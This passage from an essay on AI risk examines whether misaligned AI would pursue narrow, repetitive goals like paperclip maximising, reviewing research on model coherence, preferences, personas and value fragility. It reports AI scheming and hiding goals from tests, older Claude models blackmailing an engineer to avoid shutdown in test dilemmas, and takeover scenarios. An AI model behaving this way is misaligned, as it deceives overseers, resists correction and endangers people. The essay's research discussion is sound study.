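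Carlsmith defends his weaker version with an example. Bob ate out on Saturday in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian. With no other information, we should think it quite likely that he ate Chinese food. Suppose we then learn that he went golfing last week, although the town has far more cinemas than golf courses. The same kind of guess would have been wrong about his hobbies, but we learn little from that about his taste in food. Likewise, we know that networks learn to add, but we can't tell from that alone which goals training favours.

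This seems a fair answer to the claim that counting provides no evidence, though even on this argument, better information about Bob would quickly outweigh the number of restaurants. Belrose and Pope offer some comparable information about neural networks. They say that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that nobody is watching. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less, which is a very confident estimate to base on general tendencies.

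A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* objected that friendly goals are rare on almost any measure, unless someone builds specific information about people into the measure. The post's author replied that clever animals with legs are common, even though only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs. They are common because it is easy for a selection process to favour legs. Nobody knows how easy it is to create a process that favours leaving humans alive.

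The two disagreed less than it first appeared. The commenter offered some made-up figures, starting with a 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ chance that a random superintelligent network would be friendly. Learning from human text raised this to about 20 per cent, and further training raised it to perhaps 50 per cent. With these figures, the starting chance has very little effect on the final estimate.

Belrose and Pope also question whether an AI must have an inner goal that one could pick from a list. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model suggests many plans for an operation and a second program picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough suggestions, the second program might pick a plan in which the staff clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate. They see no reason to expect it to pick a plan for blackmailing the hospital's managers. The system would produce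 a useless, repetitive result without anything like a desire to avoid lawsuits. This is a reasonable account of a program that filters suggestions, but it may not fit a system that plans over months and adjusts as circumstances change.

### Evolution as a precedent

The evolution analogy rests on the fact that few people want to spread their genes for its own sake. Alexander wants children, but he does not want to donate to hundreds of sperm banks. A speaker in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about AI risk, expects that as people gain more power, what they want will diverge further from what evolution selected for. Parents' love for their children already does less to spread genes than it once did. If people could move their minds into computers, that love would no longer spread genes at all.

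*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, criticises the book for relying on the analogy between evolution and AI training without offering a theory that data could refute. The two processes also differ in important ways. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second would make about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Evolution changes the mix of human genes only slightly in that time, and most of what a person has learned disappears at death unless culture passes it on. Evolution therefore had little control over what people learned to want. AI developers, by contrast, adjust the network that does the learning, and can do so many times while watching how it behaves.

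Alexander's remark about reptiles also suggests a difference in timing between human evolution and the training of language models. Humans acquired their desires long before anyone had the concept of an allele, and learning the concept did not make them want to spread alleles. Developers train a language model on human writing first and then train it to carry out tasks, so it could have a concept of kindness before it has any lasting goals. Evolution is a closer analogy for a system that develops its goals before it understands people.

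The evolution analogy works badly as a prediction of a dull future because evolution did not stop at one simple value, as Heylighen's examples show. A commenter on the LessWrong post asked why evolution, which is not interesting in itself, could create something interesting if machine learning could not. Part of the answer is that people judge by human values, so they are bound to find those values interesting. An observer who cared only about squiggles might disagree, but even that observer would have to admit that humans want many different things.

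Whether training would do the same may depend on how varied the training is. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an analysis from December 2025, treats motives as patterns in a network that gain influence when they lead to behaviour that training rewards. A model can earn high scores by scheming for a long-term goal or by wanting reward directly. It can also earn them with a kludge, a patchwork of motives that each apply in certain situations, such as wanting to pass tests when writing code and wanting to please the user in conversation.

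A patchwork of motives may be quicker to act on, but it works badly in situations that none of the motives covers. More varied training therefore favours a general motive, which can guide the system in any situation. If developers use only a few kinds of reward, one motive for each kind may be enough. So a system trained on many different tasks could end up with fewer final goals than one trained on a narrow range.

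The model describes the motives an AI has after training, and a patchwork of motives might not last. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says the model's most important omission is how an AI's own reflection might change its motives. Ngo expects many values to give way to a few during this reflection.

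## What present AI systems show about goals and sameness

The most direct evidence about which goals training produces comes from language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and most AI agents. Nobody can yet reliably identify a model's goals by examining its network, so researchers mostly infer them from its mistakes and choices.

### Wrong in the same way, or wrong at random

If a paperclip maximiser failed to do what people asked, its failures would have a pattern, because they would all serve paperclips. A merely confused machine would fail differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this contrast into a measurement. They usually gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

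error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their own average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a mean squared error of 16, all of it from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half is right on average, so its error, also 16, comes entirely from variance. A third model that answers 12 and 16 equally often has a squared bias of 16 and a variance of 4, so variance makes up 20 per cent of its error. Hägele and colleagues call the percentage of error that comes from variance error-incoherence. For multiple-choice questions, they use a version of the formula that compares probabilities.

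Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about attitudes that could make an AI dangerous. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Since harder questions take longer, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts varied more than the shorter ones, although they were about equally accurate.

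Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were if anything more random, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias shrank much faster than their variance. They infer that models learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it steadily.

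Averaging several answers reduces the variance, but an agent in the real world often cannot undo an action and try again. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect advanced AI's failures on hard tasks to resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a wrong goal. Accidents can kill people, but unrelated accidents would not fill the universe with one product.

Critics object that the measure is a proportion, so it does not show how much goes wrong. If the third model's squared bias fell from 16 to 1 and its variance from 4 to 1, its total error would fall from 20 to 2, yet its error-incoherence would rise from 20 to 50 per cent. A critic who posts as RobertM points out in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that a rock is perfectly coherent by this definition. RobertM also disputes the emphasis on size, because in most experiments larger models were no more incoherent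 than smaller ones. In the Gemma 3 family, incoherence fell as the models got larger on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

A bigger problem is that consistent answers on a test are not the same as consistent aims. A paperclip maximiser taking a chemistry exam might guess at the hardest questions, so its wrong answers would scatter widely even though its goal never changed. If it were hiding that goal, it would try to answer correctly, and no one could infer the goal from its score. RobertM similarly argues that the small networks in the imitation experiment missed the target because they lacked skill, not because they were aiming at something else.

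*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result about reasoning length. A short plausible argument may support only one or two of a question's possible answers, while a long one could support several. The scatter might then come from the questions rather than the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

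Someone replying on behalf of the paper accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. Another commenter distinguished how well a thing's parts work together, compared with how well they could, from its ability to combine many things. Google is probably less coherent in the first sense than when it had ten employees, though it has obviously improved in the second. An AI could likewise do badly by the first standard and still be powerful enough to reshape the world.

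Hägele and colleagues also argue that systems which optimise a fixed objective are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems, so we shouldn't expect to get one without considerable effort. RobertM replies in a post that systems which write grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them. Critics found the same weakness in the counting argument for bad goals. In any case, AI companies are making a considerable effort to build systems that work steadily towards an objective.

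The finding that errors on long tasks tend to scatter still seems useful, but it applies to tasks with clear right answers, where Hägele and colleagues believe training rewarded roughly what its designers wanted. They worry that consistent errors will come to dominate as models improve if training rewards the wrong thing, which is closer to the situation in the paperclip story.

### A ranking of 500 outcomes

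Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked at preferences instead of mistakes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain each model's choices. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ. The chance that the model picks x over y is then

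P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

The function Φ turns any number into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50 per cent and large positive numbers become nearly 100 per cent. If x is worth one point more than y on average and both have a spread of half a point, the model should pick x about 92 per cent of the time.

Such utilities were better at predicting choices the researchers had held back when the model was larger. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random choice. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its possible results, as the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern requires. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent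 of the time.

These results suggest that a model's preferences grow more consistent with scale, but not that they grow simpler. For some goods, including human lives in various countries, Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantity N and found that a logarithmic curve often fitted very well:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

An AI whose utility function was a sum of such curves would divide its resources among many goods, as the logarithmic AI did with its 100 units of matter. The curves are the closest thing to direct evidence that the goals of AI systems are not linear. They are weak evidence about the distant future, though, because each curve describes only one good, and a model's answers about lives saved may not show how it would value a galaxy full of something.

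Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more averse to gaining power through force and to futures in which their own values had changed. Bostrom and Omohundro would expect the second aversion in agents that judge the future by their present goals. Mazeika and colleagues add that it doesn't show that the models actively resist such changes.

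The preferences of different models became more alike as the models got larger, probably because companies train them on much of the same text. If so, it may matter less which company builds the most powerful system, and the range of outcomes would be narrower.

### Does a ranking amount to a goal?

Philosophers have long complained that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, devised a harder test. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They used statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list to build 100 ladders, each with seven versions of a statement from least to most attractive. A ladder about a wetland might run from a month's protection to full and permanent restoration. They compared every rung with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model passed a comparison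 only if its chance of choosing the ladder's statement never fell as that statement became more attractive.

| Version of GPT-5.4 | Comparisons passed without reasoning | Comparisons passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, but the largest version did worse than the middle one. The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere on the ladder means failure. If each of the six steps had an independent 5 per cent chance of a dip, a model would pass only 74 per cent of the time, so Mini's best score is compatible with fairly orderly preferences. Nano's score without reasoning implies a dip at about one step in five, which is hard to explain as noise.

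Hägele and colleagues also found that allowing models to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. The increase in incoherence they reported occurred when a model spent unusually long on a question.

Rozen and colleagues, cited in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), found that how consistent a model's values appear depends strongly on how researchers elicit them.

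Even a perfectly consistent ranking might not affect what a model does. To test this, Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first worked out how seven models ranked outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. The rankings correctly predicted about 94 per cent of choices that the researchers had not used to work out the rankings. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translated from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Some of these outcomes were high in that model's own ranking and others were low.

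Other language models judged the work without being told which outcome was at stake. Leaving out ties, they preferred the work for the favoured outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The models that wrote the work could have done better, because work written after a plain instruction to try hard beat work written without it 76.8 per cent of the time. Disbelief in the sponsor may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because the models did worse work when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful.

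If a paperclip maximiser believed such an offer, it would write the best grant abstract it could to win more paperclips. The rankings in this experiment predicted what a model would pick when asked to choose, but apparently little else, so they did not work like final goals in that sense.

The results differ when choices have a small practical consequence. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they had chosen. As in Mazeika and colleagues' study, more capable models had fewer circular preferences, but they also avoided tedious work more strongly. When offered a longer and a shorter version of the same job, they chose the shorter one more often if the job was sorting words alphabetically than if it was inventing metaphors.

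The models also avoided real estate work and questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Nearly all preferred questions that resembled what they wrote when free to write anything. Wang and colleagues think training objectives do not easily explain many of these preferences, since developers often reward models for doing tedious tasks.

This looks more like a mix of preferences than a single objective, and none of them has much to do with filling space. The aversion to tedium isn't reassuring, though, because a system could dislike doing repetitive work without minding repetitive results, just as a person who hates alphabetising might still be happy for a machine to print the same book for ever.

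### One character among many

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used findings about present models to criticise older arguments about AI risk. He wrote that many predictions of disaster tacitly assume that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", whereas his company's researchers have found models to be far more psychologically complex. In his account, models acquire a vast range of human-like motives, or personas, from the text they learn to predict, and later training mostly selects among these personas rather than creating a new goal from nothing.

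Anthropic calls a version of this idea the persona selection model. On this view, a language model is like an author who can write many characters, one of which is the assistant that users talk to.

If this account is right, the first motive that works in training may belong to a whole character, with a mixture of tastes, loyalties and scruples that people have already described in books. It need not be as crude as the fondness for bright objects in Alexander's robot. This is probably the best reason from present systems to think that squiggle-like goals are atypical.

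A model with a human-like character may still be dangerous. Amodei suggests that it might copy the rebellious AIs of science fiction, or conclude that it is playing a video game whose aim is to defeat everyone else. It might also develop a personality that we would call paranoid or violent in a person. He considers misalignment a real risk, though he rejects the view that first principles show it to be inevitable, or even probable. The dangers he lists differ a good deal, so his account suggests a wider range of outcomes than the paperclip story.

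MIRI replied that Amodei had misunderstood the argument. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *On The Adolescence of Technology* and quotes the reply. In it, Yudkowsky repeats that a superintelligence with a hundred goals would produce the same results as one with a single goal. He imagines a utility function that gives points for paperclips, staples, giant mechanical clocks and so on, with the value of each levelling off at its own rate.

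A world of paperclips and a world of paperclips and clocks may well count as the same result for people who would be dead either way. But the worlds differ in internal variety, and how much they differ depends on the rates Yudkowsky mentions.

Amodei's claim is about which goals models have as well as how many. Most characters in human writing care somewhat about other people, but none of Yudkowsky's hundred goals involves caring about them. The reply does not address this difference, although Yudkowsky could answer that playing a caring character is not the same as caring.

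### Teaching reasons instead of refusals

Developers have tested how far a trained character carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked with older Claude models that sometimes misbehaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues think this happened largely because safety training had covered conversations but not tool use, so the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in fiction might. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of these dilemmas when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits the persona account well.

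At first Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time, averaged over three dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of reducing this.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Rate of misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 examples of refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the model also explains its values | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much text of that kind | about 1% |
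| A much smaller set in which the model advises users on their own ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The advice differed greatly from the tests, since the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. Yet training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like the test, and the model trained on the advice also did best in a broader audit of misbehaviour. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

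What a model learns in conversation can therefore change how it acts as an agent. But Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on close copies of a test could improve the score without improving behaviour elsewhere. After training on such copies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which never had that training.

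Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the values the models were meant to have, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models could receive the same examples and end up with different values, depending on which documents they had seen earlier. This supports one part of the counting argument, that good behaviour in training is compatible with many different goals. It gives less support to the idea that the simplest goal wins, because the outcome depended on text that the researchers had chosen.

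### Time is a river

AI could also make the world more monotonous without having that goal. Jiang and colleagues, in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They reported that the answers formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. They concluded that individual models repeat themselves, that different models give similar answers, and that this is a long-term threat to human creativity.

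Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, checked the claim with 750 new answers from 15 more recent models, using another model to record what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers and a weaver in 13.6 per cent. The answers also included sculptors, pickpockets, glaciers and about thirty rarer comparisons. In 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 other models, rivers appeared in 90.2 per cent and weaving in only 3.3 per cent. The answers therefore typically show one favourite and many rare alternatives rather than two clusters.

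To express such a pattern as a single number, Schaeffer and colleagues use the effective number of comparisons:

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the proportion of each comparison. Four equally common comparisons give an effective number of 4, while a split of 90 per cent to 10 per cent gives only 1.4. The 750 answers scored 6.2, but many of the rare comparisons came from answers that offered several metaphors. The answers that settled on one scored only 1.9, which makes them slightly less varied than two equal clusters would be.

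Schaeffer and colleagues mainly object to the standard of comparison. Jiang and colleagues scored how similar pairs of answers were and treated a score above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Answers to unrelated requests typically score only about 0.11, so almost any two answers to the same request look alike by comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found that 20 to 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two or three times as often, so some of the convergence is real.

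Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Neither team collected answers from people, many of whom might also have written about rivers. Wenger and Kenett, whom Wang and colleagues cite, did compare models with people and found that language models' responses were much more alike than people's.

Sameness can also develop during a conversation. The system card for Claude Opus 4, a report Anthropic published with the model in May 2025, describes conversations between two copies of the model without a set task. The copies nearly always turned to consciousness, and often moved on to expressions of gratitude and spiritual themes. Anthropic had not trained the model to do this. Each copy was responding to the other, so a slight tendency in one direction could grow with every turn.

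The model answers each request separately, and if a river is the most likely answer to one person's request, it is also the most likely answer to the next person's. This repetition doesn't require the model to have a goal of creating more rivers. The argument for tiling applies the same reasoning to regions of space instead of requests.

The remedies are similar too. Variety increases when each choice can depend on the others, as when someone asks for ten different metaphors at once. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably raised the measured variety of answers, so the models could produce more variety than they usually did. But asking for ten different metaphors doesn't coordinate the answers a model gives to ten thousand separate users.

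In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei warns that AI companies use much the same methods of training and alignment, which might all fail in the same way. Having several powerful AIs would then provide less variety and less protection than one might expect. But Wang and colleagues found that models differ in some of their preferences. The models largely agreed about which types of question they preferred, with a typical correlation of about 0.79, but agreed less about occupational tasks, where the typical correlation was 0.5 to 0.6 and some pairs were close to zero.

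### From present models to superintelligence

Mowshowitz accepts that it makes sense to describe present AIs as psychologically complex, but he doesn't expect this to last. He sees the complexity as a way of coping with limitations, and thinks a sufficiently advanced AI would "get over it" and act more or less optimally. He says the same happens to people who become very advanced in a narrow field.

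Chess is a good example of what he means. The best players have far fewer habits and superstitions than beginners. But strong players choose similar moves partly because they share the goal of winning, which the rules give them. Improving at chess does not make a player care less about music or family. An AI that became more capable might likewise lose its inefficient methods and keep everything it wanted. Its wants would disappear only if something else happened, such as the simplification through reflection that Ngo describes. None of the experiments on language models tested for that over a long period.

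Training might also change the motives before the AI had any chance to reflect on them. The persona account fits models that learn mostly from human writing. Developers now also train models heavily on long tasks, which rewards results more than resemblance to a human character. Amodei expects models to become more coherent over long periods as they take on longer tasks, and he worries that some destructive behaviour will become coherent and persistent too. If training on tasks came to outweigh training on text, today's assistants would be a poor guide to the goals of their successors.

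The experiments also gave the models very little power. A model's preference for alphabetising 80 words instead of 160 does not show what it would do with much more power. A model that was hiding its goals would also behave well in tests like these, and a more capable one would be better at recognising them. Good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence about a superintelligence than about a present-day assistant.

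*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, nevertheless describes most current models as pretty well aligned. The author would find it a close call to choose between the values that the model Claude 3 Opus would arrive at after long reflection and those of a typical human.

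## Slightly wrong values, repetition and worth

An AI with values close to a typical human's would still differ from people in some ways. Whether that matters depends on how fast the worth of a future falls as the values behind it move away from human ones. It also depends on what makes a future worth having, and in particular whether a good thing becomes less valuable when repeated.

### Every value except boredom

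The best-known argument that small errors would be ruinous is Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile*, an essay of January 2009. He claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it have "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are the standards people use to judge and revise their morals. Yudkowsky says that the claim relies on about three-quarters of his earlier posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, and he states some of its premises without a full defence:

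1. Human value has many parts, and losing certain parts would make the future worthless even if all the others survived.
2. These parts came from the particular history of human evolution, and most possible minds would not have them.
3. A mind that lacked one of them would not see this as a mistake, so it would not correct it.
4. Valuable things appear only because some agent that values them acts to bring them about.

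To show how much could depend on a single value, Yudkowsky imagines a mind with almost every human value except boredom, the desire not to keep doing the same thing. It finds one superb experience and replays it until the end of time, across all the space it can reach. Another mind might keep the feelings people enjoy but lose the idea that they should be about something real. It would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third might make real discoveries with nobody to enjoy them, because it placed no value on conscious experience. Yudkowsky is unsure whether this last mind is possible. He claims only that more than one such loss could be fatal to the future's worth, not that every loss would be.

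Trying new things is useful, which gives any intelligent agent a reason to get bored, but that usefulness supports only a limited amount of novelty. Suppose an agent has a trillion hours to fill. Each new experience scores somewhere between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely, and the agent can repeat any experience it has already had. An hour spent on something new scores about half a point less, on average, than repeating a favourite that scores close to 1. The chance of finding a better favourite justifies that loss only until the favourite is within about a millionth of the maximum, which takes around a million hours. The agent then repeats its favourite for the remaining 999,999 million hours. A human with the same choice would probably want something different long before the end, even knowing it would be slightly worse.

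Evolution seems to be a counterexample to the fourth premise, because no agent that valued music set out to make creatures that enjoy it. Yudkowsky calls evolution's role "morally miraculous" and evidently does not expect such luck again. But if an unguided process produced valuable things once, the premise should be that they are unlikely to appear without an agent that wants them, and someone then has to estimate how unlikely.

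### Puppet shows without an audience

Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that his view is provincial, and that a galaxy of beings unlike humans could be full of interest and value. He would welcome such a galaxy, but he argues that the wish for one is a human value, so a mind without that wish has no reason to create one.

Soares makes the same point in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He would count it as a win if artificial or alien minds filled the future with their own kind of fun, even a kind he could barely understand. In a parable, friendly humans meet the drones of an Ant Queen who wants to kill the humans and lay eggs in their corpses. The humans suggest that sentient beings naturally respect one another, and the drones answer that this is "a you thing". People may hope the queen gets what she wants, but that doesn't make her want the same for them.

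In another parable, two engineers reassure themselves that their AI will have complicated goals. The AI burns the biosphere for fuel and builds galaxies full of puppet shows, in which vaguely human figures perform strange dances. No two puppets speak the same lines. The AI never had feelings and has long since taken itself apart, so no one is there to watch the shows.

The paperclip story describes a future that is both repetitive and joyless. Soares's puppet galaxies have great internal variety, at least as measured by how much information it would take to describe them, but they still contain nothing that anyone enjoys.

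How varied a future seems also depends on who is looking at it. One of the engineers says that humans would turn galaxy after galaxy into flourishing civilisations and never use even one for squiggles. Those civilisations would all look about the same to a squiggle maximiser.

Soares says he is stating his position rather than arguing for it. With that position, he answers the charge that he cares only about humans. But his prediction that AIs won't share his wider sympathies still depends on how training forms their goals.

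### Ninety per cent right

Carlsmith, following Grace, notes that Yudkowsky's examples are quite specific ways for values to be slightly wrong. In each, something people care about is missing altogether. An AI could instead care about everything people care about, but in slightly wrong proportions or with a slightly wrong idea of what each thing is.

How much worse this would make the future depends on how the parts of value combine. Suppose a good future needs 20 things, such as novelty, friendship and contact with reality, and each is scored from 0 to 100 per cent. The future's worth might be the average of the scores or their product, in which case a zero for any one thing would make the whole future worth zero.

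| What the AI gets wrong | Worth if the marks average | Worth if the marks multiply |
|---|---|---|
| One thing is missing | 95% | 0% |
| One thing is at 90% | 99.5% | 90% |
| All 20 things are at 99% | 99% | 82% |
| All 20 things are at 90% | 90% | 12% |

The boredom example suggests that at least some parts of value multiply together, so value can disappear completely when one part is missing. But if that part is only slightly too weak, value can still decline gradually. Many small errors could add up to a large loss, though not one as complete as a universe of paperclips.

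Yudkowsky makes a broader claim, quoted by Carlsmith, about an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness. He says that if you start changing the description at random, the value of the future an AI would build from it falls rapidly.

Carlsmith thinks the closest thing to a formal argument for this is extremal Goodhart, a version of Goodhart's law about extreme cases. A slightly wrong measure can agree with the right one in every situation people normally meet. But a powerful optimiser searches a far larger set of possibilities, where the two may disagree. If they are completely unrelated there, an outcome's top score on the wrong measure is no evidence of its real value, and one should expect the outcome to be worth no more than a random arrangement of matter.

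Carlsmith illustrates this with a passage by Scott Alexander about human moral systems. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict moral rules nearly all agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. Taken to extremes, though, utilitarianism might lead to a universe of rats on heroin, religion to people singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone, and strict moral rules to compulsory libertarianism.

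Carlsmith does not think the argument is conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. The agreement need not break down in the earlier example of the four goods, where a slightly wrong weight did little harm as long as returns diminished. An assistant with a slightly wrong idea of honesty will also behave much like an honest one for ordinary purposes. The case for fragility is most convincing for an agent with enormous power, goals without diminishing returns, and nobody able to correct it.

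The phrase "almost nothing of worth" can also mean either almost nothing compared with the best possible future or almost nothing at all. Suppose the best possible future would contain a trillion trillion excellent lives, and the actual one contains a trillion. It achieves only a trillionth of what was possible, but hardly anyone would call it worthless. An argument that very few futures come close to the best one doesn't show that the others would be dull.

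### Other people's values

People also have slightly different values from one another. Carlsmith points out that some of his friends would be happy with a universe that repeats the best experience for ever, or with one where people live in experience machines, devices that supply wonderful experiences with no connection to reality. If they would still think so after careful reflection, Yudkowsky's argument implies that they are in effect paperclip maximisers.

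The same problem arises even between people who read the same blogs and think in similar ways. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. Given unlimited power, the first group might fill the universe with bliss and the second might empty it of life. Classical utilitarians could then split over the exact definition of pleasure, and each faction would regard the others' universe as nearly worthless. Nobody could trust even their own future self, whose values might shift for reasons as minor as reading a book or having indigestion.

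Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky accepts this conclusion. It could be avoided if humans would agree after thinking for long enough, but Carlsmith calls that a strong and convenient hypothesis which nobody has properly defended. Yudkowsky holds that reality corrects mistaken beliefs but not unusual goals, so an AI that resolved its conflicting motives could end up with almost any goals. Carlsmith asks why the same would not happen to people, whose motives also conflict. People share bodies, brains and much of their upbringing, which probably matters a good deal, but the general argument about extremes doesn't show how much similarity is enough.

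He himself thinks that plenty of humans would do far better than paperclips, even with complete power over the future, and that the difficulty comes largely from imagining any single agent with that power. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because none of them can impose their values on everyone else. However, he does not think a balance of power among AIs would be enough, because something good also needs enough power behind it to protect itself. A busy economy of staple maximisers and drawing-pin maximisers might be better than a monoculture, but perhaps not by much, and the humans might still be dead.

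In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson raised a similar objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. As he summarises them, they argue that nobody can use a mind's training to predict what it will want, and that minds embodying joy or value are rare. Hanson replies that this would apply to any descendants who change through selection or training, including biological ones who change through culture. He thinks that joy may be common, that a mind's training is some evidence of what it will want, and that people may be able to influence AIs over a long period instead of only at the start.

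A commenter answered Hanson with an analogy. Most ways of banging iron together do not make a good engine, but this doesn't mean that every change to an engine's design will ruin it. A skilled engineer can improve the design, while random changes will eventually break the engine. The commenter is right that deliberate change is different from drift. But it is not obvious that human values have changed mostly by design, and an essay from the research organisation Forethought predicts that they will shift dramatically over long periods whether or not AIs are in charge. The essay suggests a deal in which present-day values would govern the nearby region of space, while more distant regions would go to whatever is most valuable.

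The objection from other humans shows that a premise strong enough to rule out trusting any nearly human AI with the future would also rule out trusting most people with it. It does not show that AIs would have good values. Anyone who trusts other people with the future must believe that some differences in values are harmless, and then has to say which of an AI's differences are harmful.

### Happy paperclip makers

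A future run by misaligned AI might also contain value that none of its rulers intended. Some utilitarians argue that a civilisation of paperclip makers could be conscious and take real satisfaction in each new paperclip. The goal seems arbitrary, but so does a person's longing for a luxury watch. On this view, it matters that somebody feels satisfaction, or at least gets what they want, whether or not the object is admirable.

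Octopuses give some reason to expect such minds to be conscious. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a very simple animal that lived more than 500 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different brains, it may be a common result of processing information in certain ways, and a capable AI might have it too. A human-run future would not necessarily be designed for the welfare of everyone in it either, since people today breed vast numbers of animals for food.

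This argument seriously challenges the idea that an unwanted goal makes a future worthless, but it is much stronger for a civilisation than for a single maximiser. One AI that wants paperclips might have only one satisfied desire, however many paperclips it makes, in place of the billions of desires that people have now. Anyone who thinks that satisfied preferences matter has to decide whether the AI's satisfaction counts once or grows with every paperclip.

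Conscious workers would also be a by-product. A maximiser would keep them, like its laboratories, only while they were the most efficient way to make paperclips. It would have no reason to make their lives pleasant, and it might build them to suffer if pain were an efficient way to direct them, so such a future could be worse than one with nobody in it.

A takeover would also kill everyone alive at the time, which would be a terrible loss on almost any moral view, whatever came afterwards. People who are unsure which minds would make good successors have a reason to keep control for now. They could later hand some of the universe to strange minds that turned out to deserve it, but a takeover might be impossible to reverse.

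### A universe of identical bliss

In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft based on work with Tarsney, the philosopher William MacAskill asks what would be wrong with a future whose minds are conscious and blissfully happy but all the same. He compares two worlds with the same enormous number of people. In Variety, everyone has a very good life and hardly any two lives are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety, with the same thoughts and life history.

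If one judges a world by its total welfare, Homogeneity is better, because it has the same number of lives and each is at least as good. On this view, the best use of limited resources is to find the kind of life that yields the most welfare per unit of matter and energy and make as many copies of it as possible, as in the earlier argument for tiling. Matter arranged this way is usually called hedonium.

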